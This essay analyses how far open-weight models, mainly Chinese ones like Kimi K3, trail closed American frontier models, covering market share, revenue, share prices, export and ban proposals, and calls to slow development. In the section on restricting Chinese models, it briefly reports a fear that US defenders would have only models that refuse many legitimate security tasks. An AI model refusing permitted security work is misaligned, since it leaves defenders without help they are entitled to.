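Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 64 days after the closed model it matched. If Anthropic had held that model privately for 105 days before release, and Moonshot had held its own for 30, the private lag would be 139 days, more than twice the public one. The real delays for these two models are unknown. Anthropic was unusually cautious with Mythos, so 105 days is probably long for an ordinary release.

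The part of the lead that comes from unreleased models seems to have grown since. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released. She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, and many employees doubt that anyone can release these models safely. The sources are anonymous and give no scores or dates from which to calculate a lag. But there is public evidence that the models are very strong. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to do for more than 150 years.

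Some people at the American companies want to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. If that happened, the best public model would stop improving, and open-weight models would catch up with it within months. The measured lag would fall to zero even as the lag behind the companies' internal models grew. Open-weight developers would also lose the chance to train on the new models' answers.

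Closed laboratories also have a commercial reason to hold models back. In June, Lambert predicted in Interconnects (2026) that they would delay offering their best models to other companies' software in order to save scarce computing power for their own more profitable products and to make distillation harder.

Secrecy has drawbacks for the leader too. A model that nobody outside the developer can use earns money only indirectly, through what the company makes with it. An Anthropic spokesperson also told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

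### What customers pay for

Most work doesn't need the best model. A company can use a cheap one to sort customer messages or pull figures out of invoices, and keep an expensive one for its hardest problems. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, the five most used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in mid-July 2026 were all Chinese and open-weight. One investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' requests.

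Taboga estimated OpenRouter's traffic in three separate weeks. The closed models in this table are those of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models of the four laboratories (trillion tokens) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

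The four laboratories' traffic nearly tripled in half a year, but their share fell sharply because the whole market grew almost eightfold.

A laboratory's share of tokens is a poor guide to its share of revenue, however. Between May and September 2025, closed models on OpenRouter cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23. If those prices still held in July 2026 and all the remaining traffic went to models at the lower price, the four laboratories' 13.19 trillion tokens would have brought in about $24.5 million that week, and the other 44.81 trillion about $10.3 million. The closed models would have had 70% of the revenue from 23% of the tokens. This example shows how laboratories can keep most of the revenue after losing most of the traffic, though the true split could be quite different because prices have changed and Kimi K3 costs far more than $0.23 per million tokens.

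OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. Its customers are largely developers who can switch models easily, while many big companies buy directly from a lab or a cloud provider. Fireworks alone, at 40 trillion tokens a day, processes nearly five times as much in a week as all of OpenRouter did in July. SemiAnalysis says this is twice the volume of OpenAI's service for developers. But the OpenAI figure is from the end of March and the Fireworks figure is from August, and the market was growing very fast in between. The comparison also leaves out ChatGPT.

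Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million research papers for signs that the researchers had used a language model in the research itself. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that used only one family of models, 44% used an open-weight family, and half of those used Qwen, which was well behind the frontier at the time. These researchers may have cared more about price and being able to keep an exact copy of the model for later checks than about a few months of progress. Dunivin also estimates that 37% of the single-family papers with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9% of those with no visible link to China.

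At the other end of the market, people pay a lot for a small advantage. Lambert, an advocate of open models, writes that he would pay $2,000 a month for the best coding agent because he gets more done with it. He compares this to buying an iPhone when an Android phone would do. For customers like him, a three-month lead is worth paying for as long as the lab keeps renewing it. Anthropic and OpenAI have lately released a leading model about every seven weeks.

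Habit and convenience also protect the leaders. Taboga notes that customers buy a whole service, including the software around the model, fast servers and somebody to hold responsible when things go wrong. Published weights come with none of that. Even so, the start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

### From revenue to the next model

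A lead can sustain itself if it brings in revenue. The leading company can use that revenue to rent chips and to persuade investors to pay for more. It trains its next model on those chips, and that model brings in revenue in turn.

The two sides have very unequal revenue. Taboga gives Moonshot's annualized revenue as $300 million in June 2026. SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's above $65 billion in August, more than 200 times as much. At the late-November rent of $7.19 an hour per chip, Moonshot's entire revenue would pay for about 4,800 of Nvidia's B300 chips for a year. Its revenue has probably grown a lot since June, but the company must still rely mainly on investors.

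Within days of launching K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it had run out of computing power. K3 was also slow, producing about 33 tokens a second, compared with 73 for Fable 5.

Open-weight models could slow the closed American laboratories by forcing prices down. Lower margins leave the laboratories less to reinvest, and investors who expect lower margins will put in less. Dean Ball of OpenAI called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" for this reason, and Lambert agrees with the economic argument. Lambert welcomes the effect because slower progress gives society more time to adapt, but he doubts it is strong enough to keep OpenAI and Anthropic from becoming two of the most valuable companies in the world.

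A shortage of chips is currently holding prices up. Lambert observed in November that companies serving open-weight models were also making large profits, because customers had no cheaper option. The pressure on the closed laboratories should therefore increase once chips are plentiful, even if the lag stays the same.

### Share prices after R1 and K3

Taboga compared how investors reacted to the releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 by measuring changes in share prices. For R1, he measured from the close on 24 January 2025 to the close on 27 January, because the market reacted late. For K3, he measured from the close on 15 July 2026, the day before the launch, to the close on 17 July.

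| | After R1 | After K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large American companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |
| Z.ai | Not listed | −35.1% |

The American indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies took the worst losses. Taboga attributes the difference to price. R1's output cost $2.19 per million tokens, compared with $60 for o1-preview, so investors feared that AI would need far fewer chips than they had assumed. K3 cost about half as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used so many tokens that a whole set of tests cost only 29% less. Investors could learn little from it about the demand for chips. But it added another supplier of nearly the same product, which was bad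 for Z.ai and MiniMax, while Alibaba had its retail and cloud businesses to fall back on.

This reading is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Taboga did not subtract the movements the shares would have made anyway, and says the figures don't show cause and effect. The first period covers one day of trading and the second covers two. Both were during an earnings season, and the second also coincided with a wider drop in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Z.ai and MiniMax were not yet listed in January 2025, so nobody knows whether R1 would have made their shares fall as much.

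Still, Z.ai's 35% fall in two days is hard to blame on the general market. Z.ai had the best open-weight model for about a month, until K3 appeared. Investors evidently thought that position was worth a lot and that Z.ai had lost it. OpenAI and Anthropic fell much less, by 5.0% and 1.8%, though these figures come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where trading may have been thin.

The fear about chips turned out to be wrong, at least over the following year. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the spring of 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Cheaper tokens led people to use many more of them.

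### When a short lead could become decisive

At the current pace of progress, a five-month-old model is only a little worse than the newest one. Some people expect this to change once AI does much of the work of AI research. Each model would then help build the next one faster, and the leading lab's advantage would grow.

A follower can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in capability grows. Suppose the best closed model scores 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and closed models, which have recently gained 14 points a year, start doubling their pace every six months. One follower stays exactly six months behind, while another keeps gaining 14 points a year.

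| Months from now | Leader | Follower with a fixed six-month lag | Follower at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 153 | 153 |
| 6 | 167 | 160 | 160 |
| 12 | 181 | 167 | 167 |
| 18 | 209 | 181 | 174 |

The first follower's lag stays the same, but its distance from the leader grows from seven points to 28, which is two years of progress for the leaders at today's pace. The second follower is 35 points behind after 18 months. Its lag is only nine months, because the leader passed the follower's score of 174 in month nine, but at 14 points a year it would need two and a half years to reach the leader's current score. If progress does accelerate, the lag in months will be the last measure to reflect the widening gap.

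The table's results depend on the doubling, which is an assumption. In June 2026, Lambert said it was overblown to claim that self-improving AI would give closed laboratories an unassailable advantage, though he expected fast progress to continue. There are reasons to doubt that one laboratory could speed up alone. Experiments need chips as well as ideas, and better AI doesn't by itself supply more chips. A follower can also use AI in its own research, including the American models sold to the public. The first follower in the table must be doing something like this to stay six months behind while the leader accelerates.

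That last point is weaker if the leaders stop selling their best models. A laboratory that withholds its newest model can use it for research while followers have only the previous one. Withheld models therefore matter more to this argument than any model on a public leaderboard.

### Nearly equal models for everyone else

Lambert responds to the fear of a decisive lead by proposing to spread the technology widely. If many companies and governments can run models nearly as good as the best, no single company has much power over them, and they can defend themselves with tools close to an attacker's. He would still like the closed models to stay a few months ahead, to preserve the warning time.

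Lambert has since wondered how much that delay is worth, and at the end of October he argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3, which he considered about as capable, had been available to download for over a month without any visible disaster. But that is a short test, and Lambert admits that he is no security expert and is nervous about the claim. Epoch AI had already used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who opened it in Firefox.

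Wide access to open-weight models reduces the leader's advantage where a model only has to be good enough, as in most business software and much routine security work. It reduces that advantage less where two sides compete directly and the better model wins. It also does little for a country that lacks chips, because a rival with the same weights could run a hundred times as many copies.

Most governments have no frontier laboratory of their own and worry about losing access to other countries' models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner, even one living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and governments in allied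 countries lost access without warning. They recommend that smaller states keep open-weight models as one of several hedges, alongside negotiated guarantees of access and shared regional computing. An older model on a country's own servers keeps working whatever the US government decides, and for a country without a frontier laboratory, that reliability may well be worth more than five months of progress.

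### Restricting Chinese models

The US government has considered many ways to keep Chinese open-weight models out and has adopted few. In 2025 the Commerce Department looked at putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would bar Americans from dealing with them without a licence. Officials also discussed a security warning from the National Security Agency and an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), none of the laboratories was on the Entity List over distillation by mid-October 2026.

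The latest proposal, a milder one, would make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that the Treasury and the White House science office have discussed it. Airbnb would have to disclose because its customer service agent runs on Qwen. Two House members, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, have already questioned Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb replied that it mostly uses American models and runs any Chinese ones through approved American providers, according to 蕃新聞's *防堵技術滲透 川普政府擬強制美企公開是否採用中國AI模型* (2026).

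Airbnb's answer matters because the risks depend partly on where a model runs. Using DeepSeek's own service sends a company's data to China. Running the weights on an American server avoids that, though the model could still contain hidden flaws or political bias. Taboga argues that the rules should treat the two cases differently. Australia and the Czech Republic have so far acted only on government use of DeepSeek's products. The No Adversarial AI Act, an American bill to keep such models out of federal agencies, had not passed by August.

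American industry has mostly opposed a ban. On 24 July 2026, Nvidia and a large group of technology companies, including most of the American AI laboratories, published an open letter called *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. According to Taboga, the companies warned that a ban would deny Western companies cheap models, weaken competition and slow the spread of AI. Nvidia has an obvious interest in opposing a ban, since open-weight models run on its chips. The support of laboratories whose own products compete with those models is more telling.

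A ban would also be hard to enforce. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls on published weights can work only at certain chokepoints. Criminals and foreign states would ignore an American ban. Lambert fears that defenders in the United States would then have only models that refuse many security tasks, while attackers abroad would have models that refuse nothing.

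A ban on American use of Chinese models would do little to lengthen the lag. Chinese laboratories earn little or nothing when an American host runs their weights, unless the licence requires a share of the revenue. They would lose influence and useful feedback from American developers, but they would keep their chips, their researchers and their customers elsewhere. American companies' dependence on the models is a stronger reason for restrictions. Lambert thinks that one cyberattack with a Chinese model could lead to a sudden ban, which would leave the companies that rely on these models in trouble.

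### Funding American open-weight models

The alternative to a ban is a good American substitute, and the outlook for one improved in December. By Lambert's count, American open-weight models have usually been eight or nine months behind the closed frontier, and Chinese ones four to six. Lambert and Brand (2026) say in *Podcast #21* that Amazon's Ergo is the first American one to come close to the Chinese range. They add that Amazon's customers wanted a good open model partly because they worried about depending on China.

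Under its chief executive, Jensen Huang, Nvidia was the most generous supporter of American open models, but Lambert expects much of that funding to end after Huang's resignation in November. Nvidia still has a reason to fund open models, because if a few closed laboratories dominate AI, they can design their own chips and buy fewer of Nvidia's. It has announced its next large open model, Nemotron 4 Super, for early 2027.

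Patel doubts that money is the main obstacle. The best researchers mostly work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the rest are spread across a hundred start-ups. Even Google, Meta and xAI have at times fallen behind the Chinese labs while spending more. Thinking Machines, the start-up of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, had the best Western open-weight model in November, but Lambert still placed it far behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

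Licences are another difficulty, because Amazon wants a share of the revenue from some companies that use Ergo. Brand can't see how this would earn Amazon enough to justify the legal trouble for its customers, who could use many Chinese models under much simpler terms.

### Slowing the leaders down

Some people at the leading companies now want to slow down. An open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* came out on 28 July 2026, the day after Moonshot published K3's weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for pacing in several essays, and OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed limits for the whole industry. Mills quotes Anthropic's head of alignment, who wrote in September that development was becoming too fast for the company to keep safe.

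A close follower limits how far the leaders can slow down on their own. Closed models have recently been about seven points ahead on the Epoch index. If the Chinese laboratories kept gaining 14 points a year, that lead would be gone in six months if the American ones stopped, or in a year if they halved their pace.

Those are probably the shortest likely times, because followers find it harder to advance when there is less to copy. A private lead would also give more time than the public scores suggest. But a lead of a few months still allows only a few months of extra caution. After that, either an agreement has to include the Chinese laboratories or something else, such as a chip shortage, has to slow them. Open weights make this even harder, because anyone can continue training a published model, including people who never signed an agreement.

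A laboratory can therefore use its lead for either purpose, but it can't use the same months for both. While it does safety testing, its rivals catch up. Several employees told Mills they feared their executives would choose profits.

### If Chinese laboratories stop publishing

The lag of open-weight models could also grow if the best Chinese models stop being open. Lambert, who has met many of the people involved, thinks most Chinese laboratories published weights mainly to win users. They have less need to do this once they are famous, and good reason to charge for access if they are short of money.

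The Chinese government has so far encouraged openness. In July 2026, in the week of K3's launch, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that China was committed to open-source AI. As far as Lambert knows, no senior Chinese leader had spoken publicly on the subject before. He takes the speech as a sign that Beijing did not consider the current models very dangerous. If so, a serious incident could change its view. A company can also change its policy quickly. Just after K3's launch, Alibaba promised to publish the weights of Qwen 3.8, then its largest model, but four months later it kept the largest Qwen4 model closed.

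If Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek all did the same, the lag between Chinese and American models would not change, but open-weight models would keep falling further behind until someone else published a better model than Kimi K3.1 Pro. In early December 2026 the nearest American candidate, Ergo, was still about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.
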